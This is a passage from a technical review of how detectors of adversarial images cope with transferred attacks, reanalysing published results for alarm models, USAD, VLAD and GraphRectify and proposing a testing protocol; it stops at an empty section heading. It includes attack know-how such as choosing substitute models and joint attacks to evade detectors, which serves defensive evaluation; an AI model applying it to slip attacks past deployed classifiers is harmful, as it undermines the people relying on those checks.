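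Both models improve on the FGSM alarm model by less than their recalls suggest. Suppose again that the alarm scores follow two bell curves of equal width. With a false-alarm rate of 38% instead of 19%, the FGSM model would catch about 70% of transferred examples instead of 48%. Training on transferred examples would then add about 8 percentage points of recall, and the rest of the increase would come from sounding the alarm more often. At a 38% false-alarm rate, the combined model would catch about 83%, so it may be the best of the three at telling attacks from benign images and just have a badly placed cut-off.

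The training mix could explain the cut-off. If Sperl and colleagues trained the combined model on five sets of adversarial examples and one set of benign images, its training data contained five attacks for every benign image. A network trained for accuracy on that mix will label doubtful cases adversarial. This does little harm on MNIST, where few cases are doubtful, but CIFAR-10 has many, so a defender there would want to balance the two classes or use an adjustable threshold.

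Sperl's later experiments with DA3G, the gradient-based detector, suggest that mixing attacks need not greatly reduce detection performance by itself. When he trained it on 40,000 direct examples from PGD, DeepFool and C&W, the AUC ranged from 0.93 to 0.99 across six targets. On KerasExC it was 0.93, compared with 0.97 to 0.98 when he trained and tested on one attack at a time. The number of examples mattered more, with the AUC falling to between 0.79 and 0.89 for 1,000 examples and between 0.56 and 0.72 for 100.

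Sperl and colleagues don't say whether the combined alarm models saw any transferred examples in training, only that they used all the attack methods. On KerasExC, the published scores imply that the adversarial share of the test pool is 0.83, while adding the transferred examples would raise it to about 0.86. If the training data contained the same kinds of examples as the test pool, the transferred ones were probably left out. If so, training on a varied set of direct examples would improve detection of transferred ones, and defenders wouldn't have to guess the attacker's substitute model.

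A detector trained on several direct attacks is not necessarily ready for new ones, though. *NeuroTrace* (2026) trains a detector on a mixture of attacks and tests it on each of them. It calls the result "multi-attack robustness" because the detector has already seen every attack in the test. The combined alarm model's scores on direct examples also measure multi-attack robustness in this sense.

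### Where the 0.932 comes from

Sperl and colleagues claim "superior performance" for the combined models. They report that the combined model for KerasExC has an F1-score of 0.932 on all the attacks together, far higher than any single-attack model scores on its own attack. But the same model scores only 0.741 to 0.772 on the individual direct attacks.

The pooled test set explains the difference, since flagging every image in it would already score about 0.91. The combined model catches 97% of the attacks in the pool and flags 57% of the benign images, which is enough to beat that by about 0.02. With the same error rates on a set that is half adversarial, it would score

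$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.97}{1 + 0.97 + 0.57} \approx 0.76.$$

Sperl reports 0.77 for this test in his thesis, which agrees to within rounding. The same correction lowers ResNet's pooled score from 0.864 to about 0.80, which also matches the thesis. Most likely, he reduced the adversarial part of the pool to the size of the benign part, and the alarm models behaved as before.

In nineteen of twenty cases, the combined model has a lower F1-score than the single-attack model trained on the attack being tested. The exception is C&W on KerasExC, where the combined model scores 0.741 and the single-attack model 0.733. The thesis therefore drops the claim that the combined model is superior. Sperl writes that performance decreased slightly, but he still recommends a combined model in practice because it covers several attacks and the defender has to train only one model.

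### Joining the single-attack alarm models

A defender could also keep the five single-attack models and combine their outputs. Sperl and colleagues leave the rule for combining them to the operator and don't test any, but the published error rates put some limits on how well a combination could perform.

The false-alarm rates on KerasExC are 0.19, 0.24, 0.16, 0.17 and 0.16. If any single model can trigger the alarm, the joint rate must be at least 24%, the rate of the worst model. It can be at most 92%, the sum of the five, which would happen if no benign image set off two models. If the models made their mistakes independently, the rate would be

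$$1 - 0.81 \times 0.76 \times 0.84 \times 0.83 \times 0.84 \approx 0.64.$$

The recovered recalls allow the same calculation for transferred examples. Complete overlap means here that every image flagged by a quieter model also sets off the more trigger-happy ones. Each cell again gives attacks caught, then benign images flagged:

| Rule on KerasExC | Complete overlap | Independent models |
|---|---|---|
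| Any one model fires | 48% / 24% | 93% / 64% |
| At least three fire | 42% / 17% | 35% / 5% |
| All five fire | 35% / 16% | 1% / 0.02% |

Even with independent models, the first rule would do slightly worse than the combined alarm model, which catches 92% and flags 56%. The models are also unlikely to be independent, because all five take the same activations as input, and those trained on FGSM, BIM, PGD and DeepFool score almost identically on one another's attacks. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) tested the any-alarm rule on three detectors of other kinds and found that it added little security, because examples that fooled one often fooled the others.

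On MNIST the first rule looks much better, whatever the overlap. It would catch at least 90% of transferred examples on LeNet and 93% on KerasExM, because the C&W models alone catch that many. Its false-alarm rate would be at most about 9% on LeNet and 8% on KerasExM.

Majority voting can miss an attack that only one model detects well. On KerasExC, the C&W alarm model catches 72% of direct C&W examples, but the other four catch only 30% to 37% each, so they would often outvote it. *TAD* (2022) describes the same problem in network intrusion detectors, where some attacks change only a few features and most of the detectors miss them. Dempster-Shafer combination and a Bayesian average, which take more information into account, did better than majority voting.

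The vote worked well for malware. In *On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples* (2024), a majority vote of three detectors caught 94.39% of unaltered malicious files and flagged 0.99% of harmless ones. It also caught malicious files that had been altered to avoid detection, as long as they didn't get past most of the detectors. The three detectors work quite differently from one another, which isn't true of the five alarm models.

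A defender can fit a model to combine detectors' scores instead of choosing a rule by hand. *Unity is strength* (2021) feeds the scores of three adversarial-example detectors into a logistic regression, which learns how much weight to give each. This combination outperformed the detectors used alone. Alarm models output probabilities, so the same method would work with them. The regression would need to be trained on benign images and attacks that the alarm models weren't trained on; otherwise, it would give those models too much weight.

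### Training on several substitutes

When the attacker's substitute model is unknown, the obvious remedy is to train on several substitutes. Recent evidence on this comes from classifiers rather than detectors of adversarial examples. Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, applied adversarial training to five deepfake detectors, which are classifiers that label a face as real or fake and are the targets of the attack. Adversarial training makes them more resistant to perturbations but does not teach them to flag perturbed inputs.

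The training sets were 80% clean images and 20% adversarial ones. The adversarial images came from FGSM, PGD and FPBA, an attack designed for deepfake detectors, either separately or together. In some runs, Serrano and colleagues made the images on the classifier's own architecture, and in others they used several architectures. They trained on one collection of faces, FaceForensics++, and tested on that and on another, Celeb-DF-V2. The table gives the average share of attacked images that a classifier got wrong when the attacker used a different architecture:

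| Adversarial training | Same dataset | Other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.7% | 55.8% |
| PGD, own architecture | 34.2% | 59.9% |
| FGSM, own architecture | 37.1% | 66.0% |
| Three attacks, own architecture | 20.1% | 60.8% |
| Three attacks, several architectures | 6.2% | 57.0% |
| FPBA, several architectures | 25.9% | 48.9% |

On the familiar dataset, training on three attacks instead of PGD alone reduced the error rate from 34.2% to 20.1%, and adding other architectures reduced it to 6.2%. As in the alarm-model experiments, though, the training architectures included the attacker's, so the 6.2% is little evidence of the error rate against a substitute model the defender had not anticipated.

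On the other dataset, most of these strategies left the classifiers slightly more vulnerable than no adversarial training at all. Serrano and colleagues suspect that the classifiers overfitted to the perturbations they had seen. Leaving an attack out of training made things worse. Classifiers trained on FGSM and FPBA got 72.9% of PGD images wrong on the other dataset, compared with 66.7% for classifiers with no adversarial training. (The raw error rates are a safer guide than the mitigation rates published beside them. For training on a single attack, the mitigation rates compare an average over all three attacks with the original classifier's result on only one.)

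The classifiers were already weaker on clean images from Celeb-DF-V2, with an AUC of about 0.80 against 0.95 on FaceForensics++, so some of the errors on Celeb-DF-V2 are unrelated to attacks. The averages may also make the defence look stronger than it is, because an attacker with several substitute models needs only one that works. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) finds that averaging over source models can substantially understate how vulnerable a target is.

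These results suggest that training alarm models on examples from several substitutes is worth trying, though the benefit may not extend to unfamiliar data. A defender could also use adversarial training on the classifier and add an alarm model. Because adversarial training changes the classifier's weights, and therefore the activations that the alarm model reads, the defender would have to train the classifier first and the alarm model afterwards.

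## Do other detectors cope better?

A detector trained without attacks can't overfit to one attack method or one substitute model. USAD, a detector of this kind, flagged nearly every batch of transferred examples in its published test, but it judges images 50 at a time, which is much easier than judging them one by one. The evidence for single images is less direct. Some of it comes from detectors that monitor a different model from the one under attack, so even a direct attack is a transferred one for the monitored model.

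### Comparing a batch with clean data

*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats detection as a statistical test. The defender keeps a set $X$ of clean reference images, collects incoming images in batches, and tests whether each batch $Y$ could plausibly come from the same distribution as $X$. The test compares features from the target model's last hidden layer. The defender therefore needs access to the model but no adversarial examples to train on.

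Earlier tests of this kind mostly used the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which roughly compares the average position of two sets of images in feature space. Zhou and colleagues argue that an attack can leave the average almost unchanged while changing how widely the features spread and how stable they are. They measure each with its own statistic.

The first is the **variance discrepancy**, or VD. Let $\ell$ be a similarity score between the features of two images, equal to 1 if the features are identical and close to 0 if they are far apart. The spread of a set $Z$ is then one minus the average similarity between two different images in it:

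$$V(Z) = 1 - \frac{1}{|Z|(|Z|-1)} \sum_{i \ne j} \ell(z_i, z_j), \qquad \mathrm{VD} = \left(V(X) - V(Y)\right)^2.$$

If two clean images have an average similarity of 0.3 and two incoming images average 0.5, the spreads are 0.7 and 0.5, and VD is their squared difference, 0.04. Because the difference is squared, VD rises whether the incoming images are more tightly clustered or more scattered than the clean ones.

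The second is the **perturbation-based covariance discrepancy**, or PCD. For every image, the defender makes several copies with a little random noise, runs them through the model and computes the covariance matrix of the resulting features. This matrix describes how much the features vary under noise, and in which directions. The defender then compares the matrices from the two sets:

$$\mathrm{PCD} = \bar\rho(X, X) + \bar\rho(Y, Y) - 2\,\bar\rho(X, Y),$$

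where $\bar\rho$ is the average similarity between two matrices, one from each of the sets named (never an image's matrix with itself). If the incoming images respond to noise as clean ones do, all three averages are about equal and PCD is close to zero.

PCD should react to images near a decision boundary. When Zhou and colleagues moved the incoming points in a two-dimensional toy problem from 0.20 to 0.02 away from the boundary, PCD rose from 0.0001 to 1.64, while VD stayed at about 0.003. PCD could therefore help detect transferred examples if they often stop close to the target's boundary, as in the earlier linear example.

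USAD combines the two numbers into one score, using clean images to estimate how much each normally varies and how much they overlap. To set the threshold, it pools the reference images and the batch, randomly splits them into two new groups many times, and recomputes the score each time. It flags the batch if the real score is higher than 95% of the reshuffled ones. When the whole batch is clean, the real split is like any other random split, so the false-alarm rate is at most 5% per batch.

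### Examples from other networks

In the transfer experiment, the target is a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Zhou and colleagues made adversarial examples on two WideResNets (ResNets with more channels per layer) and on a Swin Transformer, which uses attention instead of ordinary convolutions. They then tested batches of 50 examples using ResNet-18's features. (Their table lists the attacked networks as "target models", but for ResNet-18 they are substitutes.)

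The perturbation budget was 4 grey levels out of 255. The attacks were FGSM, BIM, PGD, C&W and AutoAttack, a standard bundle of several attacks. These are the averages over the five attacks, as a share of batches flagged:

| Examples made on | SAMMD | MMDAgg | MMD-FUSE | MMD-DUAL | VD alone | PCD alone | USAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (direct) | 0.658 | 0.844 | 0.979 | 0.990 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
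| WideResNet-28 | 0.379 | 0.467 | 0.850 | 0.919 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| WideResNet-70 | 0.365 | 0.451 | 0.881 | 0.938 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Swin Transformer | 0.391 | 0.566 | 0.974 | 0.987 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The four methods on the left all use MMD, and all do worse on transferred examples. SAMMD, the simplest, flags 99.5% of batches of direct AutoAttack examples but fewer than 40% of batches made on any other network. FGSM is an exception, as SAMMD's score rises from 0.610 on direct examples to 0.769 and 0.792 on examples from the two WideResNets.

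SAMMD's result is also useful evidence about the alarm models. SAMMD isn't a classifier trained on direct examples, so overfitting to direct attacks can't easily explain why it does worse on transferred examples. At least some of these must be harder to tell from clean images on the target, whatever the detector was trained on. VD and PCD still detect them, though, so the target's features still show signs of the attack.

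One possible reason is that many of the examples failed to fool ResNet-18. Zhou and colleagues don't report the success rate. If most failed, SAMMD may have missed mainly harmless images, and USAD may have detected the perturbation whether or not it changed the classification. An operator would probably still want to know about a failed attack, but including failed attacks makes this a different test from that of Sperl and colleagues, who recommend discarding images that don't fool the target.

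The perfect scores also make it impossible to tell whether USAD gets worse on transferred examples. On direct PGD examples with the same budget, it detects every batch of only ten images, so with 50 it could lose a good deal of sensitivity and still score 1.000. A drop would be easier to see at a budget of one grey level, where USAD scores only 0.219 on direct BIM examples, but Zhou and colleagues report transfer results only for four grey levels.

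SAMMD's scores also need some caution. On direct PGD examples, it scores 0.562 in the transfer experiment but 0.832 in the main one. The network, budget and batch size are nominally the same in both, so something else must have differed. The drop on AutoAttack is much larger than this discrepancy, so it is probably real, but small differences between the rows may not be.

VD alone does almost as well as USAD here and takes 0.016 seconds per batch instead of 0.132. It could be the better choice against an outside attacker who knows nothing about the detector.

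### Why a test power of 1.000 is not an F1-score of 1.000

The figures for USAD are test power, the share of adversarial batches it flags. An F1-score for single images measures performance on a much harder task. Weak evidence from each of fifty images can add up to very strong evidence, so a detector may be nearly perfect on batches and still poor on single images.

The alarm models illustrate this. On KerasExC, the FGSM alarm model flags 48% of transferred examples and 19% of benign images. Suppose that an operator runs it on batches of 50 and just counts the alarms. A clean batch produces 9.5 on average and an all-adversarial batch 24. If the operator reacts to 15 or more, and the model's errors are independent, then

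$$P(\ge 15 \text{ alarms} \mid \text{clean}) \approx 0.04, \qquad P(\ge 15 \text{ alarms} \mid \text{adversarial}) \approx 0.997.$$

An alarm model with an F1-score of 0.578 would thus have a test power of 0.997, so USAD's test power can't establish that USAD would do better on single images. This doesn't mean that the alarm model is as good as USAD, because the targets and attacks differ.

With a threshold of 18 alarms, this method would flag about half of the adversarial batches even with the weakest of the twenty alarm models, the C&W model on KerasExC.

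The batches in the transfer experiment also consist entirely of adversarial examples. In practice, an attacker's images would usually arrive among those of honest users. Zhou and colleagues tested such mixtures for direct PGD examples, again with 50 images and a budget of four grey levels:

| Adversarial images in the batch | SAMMD | VD alone | USAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.828 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
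| 30 | 0.344 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 20 | 0.196 | 0.998 | 0.900 |
| 10 | 0.052 | 0.778 | 0.350 |
| 0 | 0.040 | 0.060 | 0.038 |

With ten attacks in a batch of 50 images, USAD misses about two batches in three. VD alone does much better, so adding PCD makes detection worse here. In the earlier example of 100 attackers among 10,000 honest users, batches of 50 would contain an average of one attack in every two batches, far below any attack rate in the table.

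A correct alarm also doesn't show which of the 50 images in the batch are adversarial. Both statistics can be split into contributions from each image, and Zhou and colleagues suggest using these to rank the images for inspection. But the 5% limit on false alarms applies only to whole batches, so a ranking would need its own test before being used to reject individual users' images. Zhou and colleagues intend USAD as a monitor to run alongside single-image detectors, not to replace them.

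USAD is therefore most promising against an attacker who sends many transferred examples in a short time, for instance to find out which ones work. An attacker who submits a single image would probably get past it.

### Watching a stand-in model

For targets without dense layers, Sperl and colleagues suggest attaching the alarm model to a stand-in, which should be about as accurate as the target. Every attack on the target is then a transferred attack for the alarm model.

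The defender has an advantage here that they lack in the ordinary transfer setting. They own both models, so they can run an attack on the target, give the altered images to the stand-in and train the alarm model on the activations. If the attacker has full access to the target, the defender's training examples come from exactly the right model, with no need to guess a substitute. (An outside attacker's images come from a third model and are transferred examples for both.)

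The MNIST experiments give an idea of how well this might work if KerasExM is the protected model and LeNet is its stand-in. LeNet's transfer-trained alarm model catches about 93% of the transferred examples made on KerasExM and flags 3% of benign digits. But the 93% covers only the examples that also fool LeNet. The published scores imply there are about 3,500 of these, so if the attacker altered all 10,000 test digits at least once, they make up at most 35% of the attempts. The other 65% or more could still fool KerasExM, which is all the attacker needs, and the alarm model has been neither trained nor tested on such images.

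There is a simpler way to catch these, because the two models would give different labels. LeNet and KerasExM have test accuracies of 98.7% and 98.5%, so they can disagree on at most 2.8% of benign digits. Suppose that every attack fools KerasExM and that 35% fool LeNet as well. An operator who flags every disagreement and every alarm would catch about

$$0.65 + 0.35 \times 0.93 \approx 0.98$$

of the attacks, and flag no more than about 6% of benign digits. This is only arithmetic on results from separate tests, but it suggests that a stand-in is more useful if the operator also compares its label with the target's.

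On CIFAR-10, the same plan would raise far too many false alarms. KerasExC and ResNet have test accuracies of 88.9% and 84.0%, so they could disagree on up to 27% of benign images. KerasExC's transfer-trained alarm model alone flags 38% of benign images.

VLAD, a detector first developed for video, relies only on disagreement between the target's output and that of CLIP, a large network trained to match pictures with captions. Mumcu and Yilmaz (2024), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples*, tested it as a baseline on six image classifiers and seven attacks. They made all the adversarial examples on the target classifier, so CLIP received transferred ones. VLAD's average AUC was 0.893 on ImageNet and 0.765 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

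VLAD works only if the attack doesn't transfer to CLIP, and Mumcu and Yilmaz blame the weaker CIFAR-100 result on this dependence. They also point out that CLIP and the target model may disagree about a clean image, which causes a false alarm. An attack designed to transfer should be harder to detect, and the results for ANDA, the newest attack in the comparison, fit this. With ResNet-50 as the target on ImageNet, VLAD's AUC was 0.839 on BIM and 0.787 on ANDA. With LeViT, a transformer, it was 0.888 on BIM and 0.776 on ANDA.

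This is the opposite of DLA's weakness. DLA's filter removes attacks that fail to fool the model it monitors, which are the ones VLAD detects easily. The two approaches could complement each other, provided the models agree on most clean images.

The USAD transfer experiment also works as a test of a stand-in, with a WideResNet as the protected model and ResNet-18 as the stand-in. Seen this way, it no longer matters whether the examples fool ResNet-18, because the attacker only wants to fool the WideResNet. Zhou and colleagues separately tested the detectors on WideResNet-28's own features, with the same attacks, budget and batch size. In each cell, the test power from the attacked network's own features comes before the arrow, and the power from ResNet-18's features after it:

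| Attack on WideResNet-28 | SAMMD | VD alone | USAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 0.748 → 0.387 | 1.000 → 1.000 | 1.000 → 1.000 |
| BIM | 0.287 → 0.193 | 0.737 → 0.993 | 0.860 → 1.000 |
| C&W | 0.356 → 0.227 | 0.484 → 0.999 | 0.953 → 1.000 |
| FGSM | 0.497 → 0.769 | 0.999 → 1.000 | 1.000 → 1.000 |
| PGD | 0.367 → 0.319 | 0.321 → 1.000 | 0.959 → 1.000 |

VD does much better with features from a stand-in network that the attacker never touched. It detects all PGD batches with those features, compared with 32% with features from the network under attack. USAD also improves with the stand-in, but SAMMD gets worse on every attack except FGSM. The pattern for WideResNet-70 is similar.

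This result is a little surprising, since one would expect an attack to be easiest to detect using the model it was made for. Perturbations may show up well in ResNet-18's features whichever network they were made on. VD and USAD support this explanation, as they are also almost perfect on direct attacks against ResNet-18. If it is right, a defender could choose a stand-in model for its sensitivity to perturbations, even when the target has all the layers the detector needs. But the caveats about full batches and scores at the ceiling apply here too, and one sensitive network is limited evidence.

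### Moving a detector to a new network

The model also changes when defenders replace the classifier, and they normally have to train a new detector for it. *GraphRectify* describes a way to keep most of the old detector.

Its detector takes features from four depths in the network. A small trained layer turns the features from each depth into a vector of 128 numbers, and these four vectors become the nodes of a graph. The more similar two vectors are, the stronger the link between their nodes. In two rounds, each node mixes in information from the nodes it is linked to. A final small network uses the results and the link strengths to output the probability that the image is adversarial. The detector trains on clean images and PGD examples made on the old network.

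When the defender switches networks, the graph part stays frozen. The defender trains new layers to turn the new network's features into vectors $v_i^{\text{new}}$, and four small "rectifiers" $R_i$ to correct them. Each rectifier also receives the old network's vector for the same image:

$$\tilde v_i = v_i^{\text{new}} + 0.1 \tanh\left( R_i(v_i^{\text{new}}, v_i^{\text{old}}) \right).$$

The tanh function always lies between −1 and 1, so a correction can't change any number by more than 0.1. The main drawback is that the old network has to keep running alongside the new one.

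The experiments cover three changes of network on CIFAR-10, STL-10 (another set of photographs) and SVHN (house numbers from street photographs). The baselines are the old detector without adaptation and a detector of the same design trained from scratch on the new network. These are the average AUCs:

| Change of network | Reused without adaptation | Trained from scratch | GraphRectify |
|---|---|---|---|
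| ResNet-18 to ResNet-34 | 0.444 | 0.855 | 0.879 |
| ResNet-34 to ResNet-18 | 0.311 | 0.883 | 0.900 |
| ResNet-18 to MobileNetV2 | 0.141 | 0.781 | 0.850 |
| *All three* | 0.299 | 0.840 | 0.877 |

Without adaptation, the old detector scores below 0.5, the result expected from guessing. The paper attributes this to a change in what the features represent. That is plausible, but the attacks themselves may also be responsible. All the test attacks are adaptive, so they try to lower the detector's score while fooling the classifier, and attacked images may score lower than clean ones simply because the attacks succeeded.

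The 0.141 for MobileNetV2 is even harder to interpret. Its layers differ in size from ResNet-18's, so the old conversion layers don't fit, and the baseline uses random, untrained ones. These results are good evidence that a defender shouldn't plug an old detector into a new network, but they don't measure how many ordinary attacks it would miss.

Training from scratch is a fairer comparison, and GraphRectify beats it by 0.037 on average and by 0.069 on MobileNetV2, the least similar network. GraphRectify needs some data from the new setting to do this. With 1% of the training data, its average AUC is 0.764, below the 0.789 for training from scratch. With 5% it is ahead, at 0.878, and with 25% it reaches 0.918. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, it labels only 70.8% of images correctly, compared with 66.5% for training from scratch, so an operator would want to choose a new threshold after moving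 it to a new setting.

The baseline might also improve with more training. Its average AUC is about 0.85 with 5% of the data and no higher with all of it. On CIFAR-10, the training limits allow it to see at most 12,800 images (five passes of 20 batches of 128), although 42,000 are available. GraphRectify has the same limits during adaptation, but its frozen part has already had ten passes on the old network. Longer training from scratch could narrow GraphRectify's lead on CIFAR-10, which is already small (0.915 against 0.897). On SVHN, the detectors had 30 passes and the lead was much larger (0.938 against 0.819), so too little training is unlikely to explain all of it.

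GraphRectify's handling of gradients could matter more. The method blocks gradients through the old network's vectors, apparently at test time as well as in training. If the attacks ran through the same code, they couldn't account for how changing the image affects those vectors, so GraphRectify faced a weaker attack than the detector trained from scratch. Replacing the vectors with zeros removes this limit on the attack, and that version's AUC was only 0.819. The lower score fits the paper's explanation that the old network provides useful guidance, but it would also fit a weaker attack on the full method.

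None of these tests uses transferred examples in the usual sense, because the attacks are always made on the new network. The same images are transferred examples for the old network, and the rectifiers learn from that combination. An outside attacker might instead attack the old network, which would be an obvious substitute if it was public. The images would then be direct examples for the old network and transferred ones for the new. The rectifiers have never trained on that combination, so GraphRectify's scores don't show how many of these images it would catch.

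## How should a detector be tested against transferred examples?

A fair test compares sets of adversarial images that differ only in which model the tester attacked to make them. The experiments on DLA and USAD both fall short of this. Sperl and colleagues used one substitute per target and didn't name the attack behind the transferred set. Zhou and colleagues used three substitutes and named the attacks, but didn't report how many examples fooled the target. A protocol without these gaps could look like this:

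1. Make adversarial examples on the target itself and on several substitutes, some from the target's architecture family and some from others.
2. Use the same original images, attack method and perturbation size for every set.
3. Report how often each set fools the target.
4. Score the detector separately on the transferred examples that fool the target and on those that don't.
5. Choose a false-alarm rate, set the detector's threshold to match it, and report recall at that threshold.
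6. State the adversarial share of the test set.
7. Repeat the training with several random seeds.

An attacker who knows about the detector is a harder case, which a transfer test doesn't measure.

### Which substitutes?

The most useful evidence on this comes from deepfake detectors and detectors of AI-generated images. These detectors are themselves the classifiers under attack, and the attacker usually wants a fake picture to pass as real. They correspond to KerasExC or LeNet in the DLA experiments, but no alarm model monitors them. The studies therefore show which examples transfer, but not which ones an alarm model would catch.

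Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *RAID*, made PGD examples on each of seven such classifiers and tried them on the other six, with a budget of 16 grey levels out of 255. They measured success as the percentage by which the classifier's AUC fell. Three of the seven use CLIP to extract features, and two others are closely related convolutional networks:

| Examples made on | Fall in AUC, CLIP-based targets | Fall in AUC, the two convolutional targets |
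|---|---|---|
| Another CLIP-based classifier | 78% to 95% | 4% to 6% |
| One of the two convolutional classifiers | 2% to 41% | 93% to 99% |
| All six other classifiers at once | 87% to 98% | 74% to 87% |

Attacks transferred mostly within architecture families. A tester using only a CLIP-based substitute would have concluded that the two convolutional classifiers were almost immune, and every other single substitute also left at least one target nearly unharmed. Attacking six classifiers at once worked against all the targets, so a test should also include a joint attack.

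The pairs in the DLA experiments were dissimilar, so they tell us little about an attacker who guesses the target's architecture correctly.

*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* separates architecture from other things that two models can share. The researchers trained 60 classifiers, combining six architectures, two kinds of pretraining and five training sets, and tested all 3,540 ordered pairs. They used AutoAttack and a version of C&W designed to survive small shifts and noise. The table gives the increase in attack success, in percentage points, when the substitute and target had a property in common and the other properties were held fixed:

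| Shared property | AutoAttack | C&W version |
|---|---|---|
| Exact architecture | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Training data | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Broad family (convolutional or transformer) | 3.7 | 7.1 |

Under both attacks, a model's broad family matters less than its exact architecture or pretraining, and under the C&W attack it also matters less than the training data. Two models that started from the same public checkpoint can share weaknesses even if their architectures differ, so a tester should vary the pretraining and training data as well as the architecture.

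This study also shows that average success rates can be misleading. Across all substitutes, the mean success rate was 7.21% for AutoAttack and 19.52% for the C&W version. The researchers then excluded substitutes with the target's architecture or its complete set of training fakes, and counted an image as a success if either attack on any remaining substitute produced a version that fooled the target. Even with these exclusions, the success rate rose to 64.48%. This is an upper limit, since a real attacker wouldn't know in advance which version works, but an attacker who can keep trying may get close to it.

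Besides recall for each substitute model, the tester can report the share of original images for which at least one transferred version fools the target model and evades the detector. If the detector misses different images for each substitute, this share could be far larger than one would expect from the average miss rate.

Adversarial examples can also transfer between families of classifiers. In *Fragile Reconstruction*, Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2026) attacked three kinds of classifier that pass a picture through part or all of an image generator and measure how well it is reconstructed. Examples made on one kind reduced the accuracy of the others to about 50%, even when the classifiers had been trained on pictures from different generators. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the reconstruction errors that all three rely on.

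Half of the test pictures were real, so 50% accuracy is no better than guessing, though it is well above the near-zero accuracy under direct attack. In two of the six pairings, the average was 50.00% with no variation, which suggests that the target gave every picture the same label. Still, a transfer test should treat two models that rely on the same signal as related, even if their architectures differ.

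At least one substitute should be a defended model, especially if the target is defended. In experiments by Fenaux and colleagues, the best attack from a defended substitute raised the error rate of defended CIFAR-10 targets by 17.19 percentage points, compared with 4.61 points for the best attack from ordinary substitutes.

A tester can use a selection of substitute-target pairs instead of every combination. Awad and colleagues could have formed 5,184 pairs from their 72 models, but chose eight substitutes and sixteen targets that varied in architecture, training and size. For a single protected target, half a dozen well-chosen substitutes would be much better than one. If the detector trains on transferred examples, the tester should keep some substitutes out of its training, so that the result doesn't depend on correctly guessing which substitute an attacker will use.

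### The same attack at the same size

If the direct set comes from one attack and the transferred set from another, the effect of changing attacks can look like an effect of transfer. That effect could be large. Serrano and colleagues found that, after adversarial training on PGD images, their five deepfake classifiers misclassified at most 0.3% of PGD images but between 7% and 43% of FGSM images.

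Perturbation size has a similar effect. When Eddoubi and colleagues made examples against six classifiers together and tested them on the seventh, AUC fell by an average of 65% with a budget of 8 grey levels and 87% with 32. A larger budget may also make the examples easier to detect, so a recall figure is hard to interpret without the perturbation size. Since an outside attacker may accept a more visible perturbation to make the attack transfer, it's worth testing two or three sizes, each with its own set of direct attacks.

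DeepFool and C&W determine their own perturbation size, so the tester has to measure the average size and report it for each set. The tester should also look at the images to check that people can still recognise them. *Feature Squeezing*, a 2017 paper on a detector that compares the target's outputs on simplified copies of an image, leaves out DeepFool on MNIST because people could no longer recognise the altered digits. Such an image isn't an adversarial example under the usual definition, even if it fools the target.

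### Transfers that fail

The success rate can fall so far that little of the test set is left. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reviewed more than a hundred transfer attacks and found no standard way of evaluating them. They then ran the attacks under common settings, usually making 1,000 examples on a ResNet-50. These are the success rates for two of the methods in the DLA experiments:

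| Target | FGSM | BIM |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (direct) | 49.2% | 99.6% |
| VGG-16 (convolutional) | 54.6% | 36.5% |
| ViT (transformer) | 11.9% | 7.5% |

BIM fools the model it attacks far more often than FGSM does, but it fools the other two less often. On the transformer, only 75 of its 1,000 examples succeed. A recall measured on 75 images could easily be off by ten percentage points by chance, so the tester should report the number of successes as well as the recall.

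Pooling successful and failed transfers can hide a serious weakness. If a detector caught 90% of the 925 BIM examples that fail on the transformer but only 40% of the 75 that succeed, its recall on the whole set would be about 86%, even though it missed most of the successful examples.

Sperl and colleagues therefore have a good reason to discard failed examples. But an outside attacker will usually send many failures before a success, and an alarm on any of them could warn the operator. Testing on failed transfers would also add a control that the DLA experiments lack. If an alarm model flags failed transfers as often as successful ones, it is probably reacting to the perturbation rather than to the wrong answer.

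Direct attacks can fail too, as the FGSM column shows, so the tester should separate them in the same way. The tester should also start from images the target classifies correctly, as the study of 60 deepfake classifiers does. Otherwise, a mistake the target would have made anyway counts as a successful attack.

### Recall at a fixed false-alarm rate

A detector can catch more transferred examples just by flagging more images overall, including benign ones, and this accounts for much of the apparent improvement on CIFAR-10. To rule this out, the tester can set the threshold so that the detector flags a fixed share of one set of benign images, such as 1%, and then use that threshold for every adversarial set. USAD controls its false alarms in a similar way, but for whole batches. Detectors should output a score, because one that outputs only yes or no can't be adjusted like this.

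The false-alarm rate should be tolerable to an operator. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends drawing performance curves only up to a tractable false-alarm rate, because the area under the whole curve also counts performance at thresholds that nobody would use.

Measuring a very low false-alarm rate requires many benign images. At a rate of 0.1%, the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 should produce about ten false alarms, but the count could easily be five or fifteen by chance. At 1%, they should produce about a hundred, which is enough for a reasonable estimate. The tester should measure the rate again on benign images that were not used to set the threshold.

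Stating the adversarial share costs one line. Without it, readers have to work backwards from other figures, as we did for the alarm models.

### Several training runs

A second training run can give a different result, and *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* lists training each classifier only once as a limitation. Eddoubi and colleagues repeated some of their attacks from three random starts, which measures variation in the attack but not in the trained models.

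For a small network such as DLA's alarm model, five or ten runs would take little compute. Retraining the target takes more, because the tester then has to make new direct examples and train a new alarm model, but a few such runs would show whether the result depends on one particular target. In each run, the tester can subtract the recall on transferred examples from the recall on direct ones. This difference should vary less between runs than either recall alone if a detector that happens to be weak is weak on both kinds of example.

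More images can't make up for having few substitutes. A tester with 10,000 images and two substitutes learns a lot about those two but very little about a third. The study of 60 deepfake classifiers estimates the uncertainty in its result by leaving out one classifier at a time, both as substitute and as target, and measuring how the result changes.

### If one input in a thousand is an attack

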